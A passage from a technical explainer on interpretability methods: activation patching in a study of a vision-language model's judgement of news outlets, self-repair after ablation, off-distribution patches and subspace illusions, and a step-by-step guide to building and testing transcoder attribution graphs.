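Two different mechanisms would produce the same curve. The model might rate the outlet at the masthead's image tokens, say in layer 10, and attention heads in layers 19 to 21 might then copy the rating to the last position. Or those heads might copy only the outlet's identity, and the MLPs at the last position might convert it into a rating. A patch at layer 21 gives a high transfer in both cases, because if the donor's vector holds only the identity, the remaining layers convert it into a rating after the patch.

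The low values in earlier layers are ambiguous too. After a patch at layer 16, later attention modules still attend to the recipient's image tokens, and the information they add about the Enquirer's masthead may outweigh whatever the donor's vector contained. This could explain why a probe found a usable signal at layer 16 while the patch had almost no effect.

Further patches could separate these possibilities. The first would replace the residual stream at all the image positions, one layer at a time. Patching before layer 1 is equivalent to swapping the picture, so the transfer there must be 1. It then falls at the layers where the answer stops depending on the image tokens. Repeating the sweep with only the masthead's tokens would show whether the information stays in those tokens. It may be spread across others, because the vision encoder mixes information between parts of the picture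 before the language model receives it.

The next step would be to patch the attention outputs and MLP outputs at the last position separately. If patching the attention outputs has a large effect, path patching can show how much of that effect depends on later MLPs at the same position. If the effect remains without those MLPs, the information that attention brought to the last position must already have been close to a finished rating.

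Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, made this kind of measurement on GPT-2 in the name task, looking for the information about which name comes first. At each of several points in the model at the last position, they trained a single direction, swapped the activation along it, and counted how often the model then answered as if the names were in the other order. It did so 11% of the time at the input to layer 8 (counting from 0), 48% at that layer's attention output and 69% at the layer's output. The rate was about 0% at the MLPs' inputs and outputs in every layer, so attention delivers the information.

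When applied to one head at a time, though, the same method gave a score of 0% for every head in layer 8. Patching the two most important heads together gave less than 20%. A study of the masthead that patched only single heads could miss the route entirely.

### Equal transfer for outlet and evidence

Liao and Cao ran two sets of patches at the last position to compare how the outlet and the quality of the article's sourcing influence the answer. In one set, the donor and recipient had the same article but different outlets, while in the other they had the same outlet but differed in how well the article was sourced.

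| Layer | Transfer, outlet swapped | Transfer, evidence swapped |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 19 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| 21 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 24 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| 26 | 1.00 | 1.02 |

The averages over layers 19 to 21 are 0.76 and 0.75, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.03 to +0.05. Liao and Cao infer that outlet and evidence feed into the same mechanism, and that the outlet outweighs the evidence because it changes that mechanism's input more.

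A small linear model shows why the inference fails. Suppose the vector at the last position is

h = h0 + b·u + c·v

where b is the outlet's standing, c is the quality of the evidence, and u and v are the directions in which the model writes them. The readout is the dot product w·h. If donor and recipient differ only in b, their readouts differ by (b_donor − b_recipient)(w·u). A patch that replaces the whole of h replaces the whole of b·u, so it changes the readout by exactly that amount and the transfer is 1. The same holds for c. The angle between u and v never enters the calculation.

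The table shows a two-dimensional example of this, with b or c changing from 0 to 1. The numbers match the gaps in Liao and Cao's two comparisons, which are 10.4 units of log-odds for the outlet and 3.6 for the evidence.

| | Separate directions | One shared direction |
|---|---|---|
| u (outlet) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| v (evidence) | (0, 1) | (0.35, 0) |
| w (readout) | (10.4, 3.6) | (10.4, 0) |
| Swap the outlet, whole vector | 10.4, transfer 1 | 10.4, transfer 1 |
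| Swap the evidence, whole vector | 3.6, transfer 1 | 3.6, transfer 1 |
| Swap the evidence, along u only | 0, transfer 0 | 3.6, transfer 1 |

In the middle layers, only part of each signal has reached the last position. If that position holds a share α of the outlet signal and a share β of the evidence signal, and later attention supplies the rest from the recipient's other tokens, the two transfers are α and β, which again don't depend on the angle.

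The equal transfers do support the conclusion that information about the outlet and the evidence arrives at the same depths in the model. This is informative because only the end points of the curves are fixed in advance, so the curves could have risen at different depths. This result would appear if the same heads carried both signals, if the model merged them into one score before moving it, or if different heads in the same layers carried them separately.

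The last row of the table is the test that would tell a shared direction from separate ones. The researcher estimates a unit direction û from pairs that differ only in the outlet. Then, for a pair that differs only in sourcing, the patch changes the recipient's vector along û alone:

h_patched = h_recipient + [û·(h_donor − h_recipient)] û

A transfer close to the whole vector's would mean that evidence acts along the outlet's direction, and a transfer near 0 would mean that it doesn't.

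Liao and Cao's steering experiment can't replace this test. They added a fixed direction to the vectors for the higher-rated outlets, which cut those outlets' advantage on badly sourced articles by 41% and kept 75% of the effect of sourcing. But in the linear model, adding the same vector to both versions of an article doesn't change the difference between them, whether u and v are parallel or at right angles.

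The gaps of 10.4 and 3.6 are differences in the model's output, so they restate the behavioural result that the masthead moves the answer further than the sourcing does, without explaining why. To explain the mechanism, Liao and Cao would need to measure the differences inside the vector.

### A different pair, a different layer

At layer 18, the outlet comparison in the table above already has a transfer of 0.46, while the Daily Mail and the National Enquirer have 0.05. Someone who saw only the outlet comparison would conclude that the judgement was well under way by layer 18, and perhaps earlier, since Liao and Cao report that comparison only from layer 18 onwards.

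The pair was probably the Enquirer and either The New York Times or Reuters, because the gap is 10.4 units and no other outlets in the main experiment are that far apart. If so, the page layout may have changed along with the masthead. But layout alone accounts for about one unit, while a transfer of 0.46 of the gap is 4.8 units.

A coarse signal, such as "reputable or not", may arrive first. The Mail and the Enquirer would have nearly the same value of it, so a patch between them could not transfer it, and their curve would show only a finer distinction that arrives a layer later. Alternatively, the later layers may respond to large differences and ignore small ones. No published patching experiment distinguishes between these explanations.

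Running more pairs would help and would take only modest compute. Eight outlets make 28 pairs, or 56 with both directions, so a full sweep over six articles and 28 layers takes 9,408 patched runs instead of 168. The sweep would have to leave out pairs with almost no gap, such as the Mail and the Mirror. The remaining results would show whether the curves for pairs within the tabloids consistently rise later than those for pairs that cross the divide. Until then, "layers 19 to 21" describes only where the model distinguishes the Mail from the Enquirer.

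### Backup after ablation

A study that removed attention heads one at a time could miss the ones that matter, because later components sometimes make up for the loss.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found such compensation in a 7-billion-parameter language model completing factual statements. They measured how much each layer's output adds directly to the logit of the model's answer, and how far that logit falls when they ablate the layer by replacing its output with the output from another prompt. For most layers, ablation lowered the logit by less than the direct contribution, although the expected drop is at least that large because ablation can also disrupt later layers. In their examples, a later attention layer contributed more after an earlier one was ablated, and late MLPs that had been lowering the answer's logit lowered it less.

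Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, turned the discrepancy into a measure:

self-repair = change in logit − change in the component's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Self-repair occurred after ablating single heads in several model families, but it was usually incomplete and varied enormously from token to token. Possibly 30% of it involved no backup component and came from layer normalisation, which divides the final vector by a measure of its size. Removing a head tends to shrink that vector, so everything left in it counts for more.

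Self-repair can hide much of a head's importance, as the name task in GPT-2 Small shows. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report that ablating all three name-mover heads changes the margin between the two names by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating all eleven heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. To find the backups, they measure every other head's effect twice, with the name movers present and with them removed, and rank the heads by how much their effect grows. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this ranking scored 0.94 at identifying the known backups, against 0.67 for the best method that examined only the intact model. The score was 0.40 when they instead removed three other heads whose removal did similar damage, so the backups compensate specifically for the name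 movers.

Whether backups really switch on is in dispute. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied four models judging statements true or false. They took the one or two neurons that carry about half of the verdict and varied their signal λ from its normal value (1) through neutral (0) to the value for the opposite verdict (−1). A backup that waited for damage would do nothing at first and then jump. Instead, the contribution of a typical later component followed a straight line:

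E(λ) = own + γλ

Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the results at two others fairly well. The slope was negative in 52 of the 68. These components push against the verdict in proportion to its strength, even in the undamaged model, so weakening the signal also weakens their opposition, which looks like repair. The components were selected because they write words about truth and falsity, so the proportion may not hold elsewhere. But seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test in GPT-2 Small's name task behaved the same way.

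On this account, setting a component to zero or to its average removes an unknown amount of the signal, while a patch from a matched prompt always sets λ to −1. This is a reason to prefer contrast pairs to plain ablation. Other components can still compensate for the patch, so it is still worth patching the promising heads together and then retesting the others. Compensation affects Liao and Cao's curve less, because a whole-vector patch replaces every contribution made at that position so far, including any from backups.

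### Activations the model never produces

Liao and Cao copied each vector from a real run, so the model does produce such vectors. Only their combination is unnatural, because the vector at the last position came from a Daily Mail page and those at the image tokens came from an Enquirer page. Patching part of a vector carries more risk, because the resulting vector may be unlike any the model produces.

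*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses a geometric example to show how patching can produce unnatural activations. If the natural activations fill a disc of radius r centred on the origin, a patch that combines the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc, 1.41r from its centre. Something similar can happen with nearly any shape except a box lined up with the axes. In real networks, the paper found that three common interventions all moved activations away from their natural distribution: adding a difference of averages, substituting an autoencoder's reconstruction, and swapping a learned subspace.

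A partly unnatural activation can still support a conclusion about the output if later layers ignore the unnatural part. A patch is harmful when it sets off a pathway the model doesn't use on real inputs, because the output may then change just as the researcher predicted. Grant and colleagues construct such cases in synthetic networks, so their work doesn't show how often they occur in language models.

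*reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying models that score other models' answers, measures how far a patched activation is from the average using the Mahalanobis distance, which scales each direction by its natural spread. It flags distances above 2 and treats a flagged patch as harmful if its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference. A threshold of 2 is too low for large vectors, because a typical draw from a normal distribution in d dimensions lies about √d from the mean. For the 3,584 dimensions of the news-outlet model, that is about 60, so the library would flag ordinary activations. Comparing the patched vector with held-out natural activations is safer. A large effect doesn't prove harm either, because a real mechanism can also have a large effect.

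### A direction that works for the wrong reason

The test for a shared direction patches only one direction of the vector. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how such a patch can mislead, starting with a network small enough to check by hand. The network takes a number x, computes three hidden values (x, 0, x), and adds twice the second value to the third, so its output is x. Only the third value carries x to the output. The first doesn't affect the output, and the second could but is always 0.

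Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 along the direction that weights the first two values equally changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the output for x = 5, even though the patch leaves the third value, which normally carries the answer, unchanged. Along this direction, the two inputs differ only because of the first value, which is disconnected from the output. The patch changes the output through the second value, which is normally dormant.

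They found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small on the name task, in an MLP that earlier research had judged unimportant. Their score is the percentage by which a patch reduces the logit difference between the two names, so a score above 100% means the patch reversed the model's average preference.

| What the patch replaces | Reduction in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole hidden activation of the MLP | −8% | 0% |
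| One learned direction in it | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, minus the part that the MLP's output weights ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Makelov and colleagues call the MLP result an interpretability illusion. They treat the residual-stream direction as a success and confirmed it with further tests of the mechanism.

Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion". They applied the removal test from the third row to the toy network's third hidden value, which both sides agree carries the signal. Removing the part of that value's direction that the output weights map to zero left only 20% of its effect, and the network returned 1.8 instead of 5. The test therefore also rejects a correct explanation. They also consider changing 4.2% of answers a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that shifting nearly half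 the logit difference is substantial for one component, because three such components could together change the answer.

The counterexample shows that the removal test can't decide the matter by itself. But it doesn't explain the oddest fact about the MLP, that patching part of it shifts the answer when patching the whole does not. Makelov and colleagues allow that the MLP might contain two real signals that normally cancel, but find it implausible that most MLPs along such a route would.

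The two sides have since overlapped. Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, also co-wrote the conference version of the paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* Christopher Potts, who also co-wrote the reply, worked on the study of unnatural activations, which counts activating a dormant direction as one such case.

It would be prudent to look in the residual stream for the directions that represent the outlet and the evidence, and to learn them from some outlets and test them on others. A direction is suspect if patching it has a large effect where patching the whole vector has none.

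### Finding a location and changing the behaviour there

Researchers often confirm a location by changing the model there and checking that its behaviour changes. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the layers where patching finds a fact are also the best ones to edit. For 652 facts known to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, they measured how well restoring the MLP outputs around each layer recovered the right answer from a noised prompt. They then replaced each fact using ROME, an editing method that makes a small change to one MLP's weights. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between recovery and editing success was −0.13, and in most layers it was near zero. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the patching result raised this to 94.8%.

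There was little variation in edit success for patching to predict, because the edits scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last. When an edit works at almost every layer, its success at one layer is weak evidence that the fact is stored there. Makelov and colleagues explain the edits' wide success by arguing that a patch along one direction is roughly equivalent to this type of edit, so the edit can also work by activating a dormant pathway.

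Hase and colleagues found a relationship between patching results and editing success when they changed the editing task to resemble the patching experiment, by making the model give the right answer to the noised prompt. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the patching results to choose a layer.

Similarly, locating an error in a network does not establish that steering can correct it. Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, studied errors in mathematical solutions where the model writes a plus instead of a minus, or the reverse. They decoded the residual stream at each layer to see which sign was ahead. In all five models, the lead peaked in the last quarter of the network for at least 70% of the errors. Yet subtracting a single direction reversed between 4% and 93% of new errors, depending on the model and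 the task. It corrected 13 of 14 in one test of Llama-3.3-70B but almost none in Phi-4, even though the errors were located just as clearly there. In Phi-4, about 15 layers all write the same sign, and the median lead was 17.8 logits, too large for the intervention to overturn.

Retraining only the layers that causal tests pick out has given mixed results. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) compared this method with ordinary fine-tuning for teaching language-model agents from an overseer's corrections. In a Qwen model, the restricted method trained 3.3 million parameters instead of 15 million. It left slightly more for the overseer to correct (0.225 against 0.205) but did less damage to behaviour that had been fine before. Across five model families, neither method was consistently better.

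Liao and Cao's steering result therefore shows that a change at layer 20 can shift the answer, which is useful for steering. It doesn't establish that the model makes the judgement there, because they trained their autoencoder only at layer 20 and so had no other layer to compare. A direction fitted at layer 12 or layer 25 might have worked as well.

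## How to build a transcoder attribution graph

Liao and Cao's autoencoder shows which features are active at layer 20, but not how earlier steps produce them or how they affect the answer. An attribution graph traces both for a single prompt.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues developed the standard procedure at the AI company Anthropic in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), using an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku. They extended a method that Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda had tried in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) on smaller models such as GPT-2 Small.

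### Why the graph needs transcoders

If a researcher trains one autoencoder on an MLP's input and another on its output, the contribution of an input feature to an output feature can vary between prompts, so an edge measured on one prompt may not hold on another. This is because the input feature acts through thousands of neurons, each of which applies a nonlinear function. For example, suppose a neuron outputs max(0, x − 1) and a feature adds 1 to x. If the other features have brought x to 0, the neuron outputs 0 with or without the extra 1. If they have brought x to 1, the extra 1 raises the output from 0 to 1.

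Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a feature for Polish surnames. Patching might show that it activates a later feature on one input, but not whether it does so on every input or whether a feature for English surnames would do the same.

A transcoder puts the nonlinearity inside the feature. The feature's activation depends on the dot product of the MLP's input with an encoder vector. The feature then adds a decoder vector, scaled by that activation, to the residual stream. Between one feature's output and the next feature's input there is only addition, attention and layer normalisation, and a researcher can hold the nonlinear parts of the last two fixed. For two features at the same token position, leaving attention and normalisation aside, the earlier one contributes

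contribution = activation of the earlier feature × (its decoder vector · the later feature's encoder vector)

to the later one's input. The dot product in brackets is the virtual weight. It comes from the trained transcoders alone, so it is the same for every prompt, and only the activation varies.

Researchers can therefore learn something about a feature without running the model. Dunefsky and colleagues took a feature in GPT-2 Small's first transcoder and multiplied its encoder vector by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens included "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so the feature apparently responds to Polish and similar surnames. Virtual weights between features are harder to use this way. Ameisen and colleagues found that many of the largest ones connect features that were never active together in their data. A graph for one prompt leaves out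 most of these connections because it includes only features active on that prompt.

### Train the transcoders

Training data come from running the original model on a large body of text and recording the input and output of every MLP. A per-layer transcoder has the form

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

where x is the MLP's input, z is the list of feature activations and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training minimises

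loss = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

This is the autoencoder's loss with a different target.

In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. If x(ℓ) is the residual stream that the features of layer ℓ read and m(ℓ) is the true MLP output, then

z(ℓ) = JumpReLU( W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ) )

m̂(ℓ) = Σ W_dec(k→ℓ) z(k), summed over all layers k up to and including ℓ

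JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. All layers train together on the loss

loss = Σ ‖m̂(ℓ) − m(ℓ)‖² + λ Σ tanh( c · ‖W_dec,i(ℓ)‖ · z_i(ℓ) )

where the first sum runs over layers and the second over every feature i in every layer. ‖W_dec,i(ℓ)‖ is the length of all the feature's decoder vectors joined end to end, and the researcher sets λ and c. Without that length in the penalty, training could lower the cost by shrinking the activations and stretching the decoder vectors to match. The tanh function levels off at 1, so a strongly active feature costs little more than a moderately active one, and the penalty comes close to counting active features. In Ameisen and colleagues' largest dictionaries, with 10 million features for the research model and 30 million for Haiku, an average of 88 and 235 features were active per token.

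The extra decoders make cross-layer transcoders large. A 28-layer model like the one in the news-outlet study would need 406 decoder matrices instead of 28. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained about a million cross-layer features for a one-billion-parameter model in 17 hours on eight H100 graphics processors.

The transcoder should be less sparse than the final graph. In a joint replication by researchers from five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compared different mixtures of sparse training and later pruning. They recommend leaving 5 to 10 times as many features active as the finished graph should contain, then pruning the excess. For anyone who wants to avoid tuning λ and c, they suggest an activation function that keeps only the k largest values, although it tends to leave many features that never activate.

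### Put them in place of the MLPs

The replacement model is the original model with every MLP replaced by its transcoder reconstruction. Each transcoder receives input distorted by the earlier ones, so errors build up from layer to layer. Ameisen and colleagues' best replacement model for the 18-layer network agreed with the original on the most likely next token for only about half of their test prompts.

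To study one prompt, they therefore build a local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt and record its internal values. Then they add an error term at each layer and position, equal to the true MLP output minus the transcoder's reconstruction. If the MLP adds 10 units in some direction and the transcoder predicts 9, the error term adds the missing 1. They also freeze each head's attention weights and the number each layer normalisation divides by at their values from the original run.

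On that prompt, all activations and logits now equal the original model's. This match is not evidence that the explanation is right, because the error terms would produce it even if the transcoder were untrained. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point but may differ from it elsewhere.

Because attention is frozen, a graph can show that attention carried information from the masthead to the last position, but not why a head attended to the masthead.

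### Compute the edges

The graph has four kinds of node: token embeddings, active features, error terms and output logits. The edge from a source feature s to a target t is

edge(s→t) = z_s · w(s→t)

which is the source's activation times the virtual weight. For a cross-layer feature, the weight adds up what the feature writes at every layer before the target:

w(s→t) = Σ d_s(ℓ) · J(ℓ) e_t, summed over layers ℓ from the source's layer to the one before the target's

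Here d_s(ℓ) is the source's decoder vector for layer ℓ and e_t is the target's encoder vector. The matrix J(ℓ) maps e_t back through the frozen network to the source's position at layer ℓ. It sums over all routes through residual connections and attention heads, where each head multiplies by its frozen attention weight and a fixed matrix. When a route passes through an attention head, the virtual weight depends on the prompt because the attention weights do.

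A single backward pass from a target gives J(ℓ)e_t for every earlier layer and position. Multiplying by the scaled decoder vectors gives all the edges from features into that target. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) point out in *circuit-tracer* that these values are exact for the local replacement model, unlike the estimates from attribution patching. Edges from token and error nodes are computed the same way, using the embedding or the error vector in place of the scaled decoder vector. Apart from a constant bias, the edges into a feature add up to its input. Token and error nodes have no incoming edges, so every path traced backwards ends at one of them.

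At the output end, *circuit-tracer*, the software library that Hanna and colleagues describe, normally starts from up to ten of the most likely next tokens, but it can also start from a difference between logits. For the newspaper question, the graph could therefore explain the same log-odds readout that Liao and Cao patched. A feature that raises the logits of "Yes" and "No" equally, because the prompt asks for a one-word answer, would then have no direct edge to the output.

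The number of backward passes grows with the number of active features. A 1,000-token screenshot with a hundred active features per token would give the graph 100,000 feature nodes. For long inputs, Ameisen and colleagues work backwards from the output, expand the most influential nodes at each step, and stop after a set number of nodes.

Image tokens enter the graph in the same way as word tokens. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used per-layer transcoders to build attribution graphs for Gemma-3-4b-it, which accepts images. *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) traced words in captions back to image patches, and found that nouns and adjectives depended on a few regions. A graph of the newspaper judgement could start at the patches that contain the masthead.

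### Measure influence and score the graph

An edge shows only the direct effect of one node on another. To find a node's total effect on the output, a researcher has to add up the effects along every path from the node to the output.

A small example graph has an outlet token, two features called F and G, and two error nodes. For simplicity, the outlet's name is one token and the biases are zero.

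| Target | Inputs | Shares after normalising |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 3 from F, 1 from an error node | 0.75, 0.25 |
| F | 2 from the outlet token, 2 from G | 0.50, 0.50 |
| G | 3 from the outlet token, 1 from another error node | 0.75, 0.25 |

The shares come from taking the absolute value of each edge and dividing it by the total for its target. They form a matrix A with a row for each target and a column for each source. Squaring A gives the strength of all two-step paths, where a path's strength is the product of its shares, and cubing it gives the three-step paths. The total influence of every node on every other is

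B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

The two forms are equal because multiplying I + A + A² + … by I − A cancels everything except I. The series is finite because edges only run forwards through the model. In this graph it ends after three terms, and the output's row of B is as follows.

| Source | One step | Two steps | Three steps | Total influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.750 | 0 | 0 | 0.750 |
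| G | 0 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.375 |
| Outlet token | 0 | 0.375 | 0.281 | 0.656 |
| Error node feeding the output | 0.250 | 0 | 0 | 0.250 |
| Error node feeding G | 0 | 0 | 0.094 | 0.094 |

The token's influence of 0.656 consists of 0.375 through F alone (0.5 × 0.75) and 0.281 through G and then F (0.75 × 0.5 × 0.75). The error nodes have a combined influence of 0.344. The two shares add up to 1 because all influence must start at a token or an error node.

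Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to summarise how much of a graph the features explain. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that begins at tokens and passes only through features, so here it is 0.656. The completeness score, as *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines it, is the fraction of each node's input that comes from features or tokens rather than error nodes, weighted by that node's influence on the output. The output gets a weight of 1 and has 0.75 of its input explained. F has a weight of 0.75 and is fully explained, and G has a weight of 0.375 with 0.75 explained:

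completeness = (1 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 1 + 0.375 × 0.75) / (1 + 0.75 + 0.375) = 0.838

Completeness is the more lenient score because it credits a path for every step that the features explain. The replacement score gives no credit to a path that begins at an error node, however many features it passes through.

Both scores ignore signs. If one feature adds 3 to the log-odds and another subtracts 3, their effects cancel, but both features rank as influential. Influence therefore helps you choose which nodes to examine, but it doesn't predict how much the answer would change without them.

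Training transcoders for a higher replacement score has proved difficult. Lindsey and colleagues fine-tuned a set of GPT-2 transcoders to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between them fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705. Draye and colleagues tried optimising the score directly and got unstable results. Transcoders are still usually trained to minimise reconstruction error.

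### Prune the graph

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph. They rank nodes by their influence on the output and keep the top ones that together account for 80% of the total. They then score each remaining edge by multiplying the share it contributes to its target node by that node's influence, and keep the top edges that account for 98% of the total score. On typical prompts this leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges.

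A pruned node still contributed something, and the scores are accurate only if they count that contribution as unexplained. Lindsey and colleagues do this by adding the node's output to the error node at the same layer and position. If a researcher pruned G from the small graph, half of F's input would come from an error node. The replacement score would drop from 0.656 to 0.375, and completeness from 0.838 to 0.643.

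Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph for one prompt, in which the model completes an acronym, at four thresholds:

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Removing the first 99 nodes lowered completeness by only 0.04, but removing the last 28, from 55 nodes down to 27, lowered it by 0.12. A person can read a 27-node graph in one sitting, but it leaves 42% of the weighted input unexplained.

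Pruning shrinks a graph more when influence is concentrated in a few features. If 500 features had equal influence, an 80% threshold would keep 400 of them, and no threshold would single out a dominant few.

### Group features that do the same job

After pruning, many of the remaining features look alike. Ameisen and colleagues gave the research model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it correctly continued with "DAG". Three features were active on the word "Digital", and they differed in the capitalisation and context they responded to. Only the word's first letter matters for the acronym, and all three features had positive edges to the same later features.

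Features are often narrower than the concept a researcher has in mind. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Features became even narrower as the dictionary grew. A graph that lists such features one by one makes each look unimportant, even when together they determine the answer.

They therefore combine related features into what they call supernodes. The members should support one another and push later nodes in the same direction. The edge from group S to group T is a weighted average over the members t of T:

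edge(S→T) = Σ f_t · (sum of t's input shares from members of S) / Σ f_t

where f_t is the fraction of t's input that comes from outside T. Members that mostly repeat what other members supply count for less.

Grouping features is a judgement call. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering them automatically by their decoder vectors or by their edges, but found no method that covered all the groupings they needed. They included some features that also respond to unrelated things, provided those features had the relevant role on the prompt. This freedom could let a researcher tell a plausible story that the graph doesn't support, so the groups need an independent test.

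### Test a group in the original model

The test is to change a group's activations in the original model and compare the effects with those the graph predicts. In the small graph, F and G each have an activation of 4, the sum of their inputs. Setting G to 0 removes the 2 units it adds to F, which leaves F at 2. F's contribution to the output should then fall from 3 to 1.5, and the output from 4 to 2.5.

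The drop in F is almost guaranteed because, with attention frozen, the edge from G to F is a fixed linear effect that runs through the same connections in both models. We learn more from checking whether the original model's output then falls by about 1.5 once its own MLPs respond to the change.

Cross-layer features complicate the procedure because they write to several layers. If a researcher added a feature's decoder vectors at layers 2 and 3 during a run, the change at layer 2 would alter the input to layer 3's MLP. That MLP's output might then already include part of what the researcher adds at layer 3, so that part would be counted twice.

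Ameisen and colleagues solve this with constrained patching. They first run the model normally and save its MLP outputs and attention patterns. Then they choose a range of layers, use the group's new activations to recalculate what it writes to each layer in the range, and correct the saved MLP outputs accordingly. They hold the outputs in the range at the corrected values and let later layers recompute. Nothing inside the range can respond to the intervention, so each change is applied exactly once.

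The measured effect depends on where the range ends. In the acronym example, the features for "Analytics" act on the answer mostly through features such as "say DA_" and "say DAG", which are in layer 13 and later. A range that ends just before layer 13 includes most of what the "Analytics" features write and lets the later features change in response. A range that extends further holds those later layers fixed, so the measured effect shrinks. Ameisen and colleagues tried every end layer for each group and reported the one with the largest effect on the answer, which tends to overstate the effect.

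The experiments usually reversed a feature group's activations instead of setting them to zero. Reversing the features for either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the "say DA_" group, as the graph predicted. Some groups needed a stronger intervention. Reversing "say _A", which contained a single feature, barely changed the answer, but multiplying its activation by −5 had a larger effect. One plausible reason is that a group rarely includes every feature that performs the same function.

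Hanna and colleagues used the method to replace one intermediate step with another. Gemma-2-2B, an open model with two billion parameters, completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin" (probability 0.44). Its graph contained a group of Texas features, and the graph for a matching prompt about Oakland contained California features. In layers 16 to 21, they multiplied the Texas activations by −4 and set the California activations to 10 times their value on the Oakland prompt. "Sacramento" became the most likely answer (0.30), and "Austin" fell to 0.09. This is good evidence that the model identifies the state as an intermediate step in finding the capital. However, multiplying by 10 can produce activations that never occur naturally, as partial patches also can.

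A control helps rule out the possibility that any disturbance of that size would have changed the answer. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) compares each group with a random set that has the same number of features in each layer, drawn from outside all the groups. For the newspaper question, a researcher could reverse the features that respond to the Enquirer's name and check whether the log-odds rise more than after reversing such a random set.

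### Per-layer or cross-layer

On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contained a seven-step path of only Copenhagen features, each activating the next. In the cross-layer graph, features in layer 1 replaced them all. The average path from tokens to output in a capital-city analogy was 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with cross-layer ones.

These chains probably arise because the norm of the residual stream grows from layer to layer in many models. Layer normalisation divides by that norm, so information fades unless later layers keep amplifying it. A per-layer transcoder needs a new feature for every round of amplification, while a single feature in a cross-layer transcoder can write to all the layers involved.

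Shorter paths are easier to read and less likely to end in an error node. If 20% of the input at each step came from error nodes, about 60% of the influence would remain after 2.3 steps and 44% after 3.7. Ameisen and colleagues' scores for another prompt fit this pattern. Cross-layer and per-layer transcoders had nearly the same completeness scores (0.80 and 0.78), but their replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37.

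But the cross-layer graph may be simpler than the model. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two kinds then reinforced each other over several layers. If the original model does this too, the cross-layer graph hides it. Per-layer transcoders are also easier to train, though Lindsey and colleagues found them worse on GPT-2, but not dramatically. Adding a linear connection from input to output reduced their reconstruction error but did not significantly improve the replacement scores on GPT-2.

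### Tools and trained transcoders

Few researchers need to write this pipeline themselves. Anthropic's *circuit-tracer*, released in May 2025, computes, prunes and displays graphs and runs the interventions. The website Neuronpedia offers the same functions in a browser for a few small models. For Qwen3-1.7B, it can also generate graphs with nodes for attention, using a method from the group OpenMOSS. These nodes address part of the gap that frozen attention leaves. Researchers can train new cross-layer transcoders with CLT-Forge or EleutherAI's clt-training, which Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* describes as suited to researchers with little computing power.

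The harder requirement is a set of transcoders for the model. The table combines the list on the *circuit-tracer* library's PyPI page with cross-layer transcoders for Qwen3 from the company BluelightAI.

| Model | Per-layer transcoders | Cross-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2B | yes | yes, with 426,000 or 2.5 million features |
| Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | yes | none listed |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | yes | yes |
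| Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | yes | from BluelightAI |
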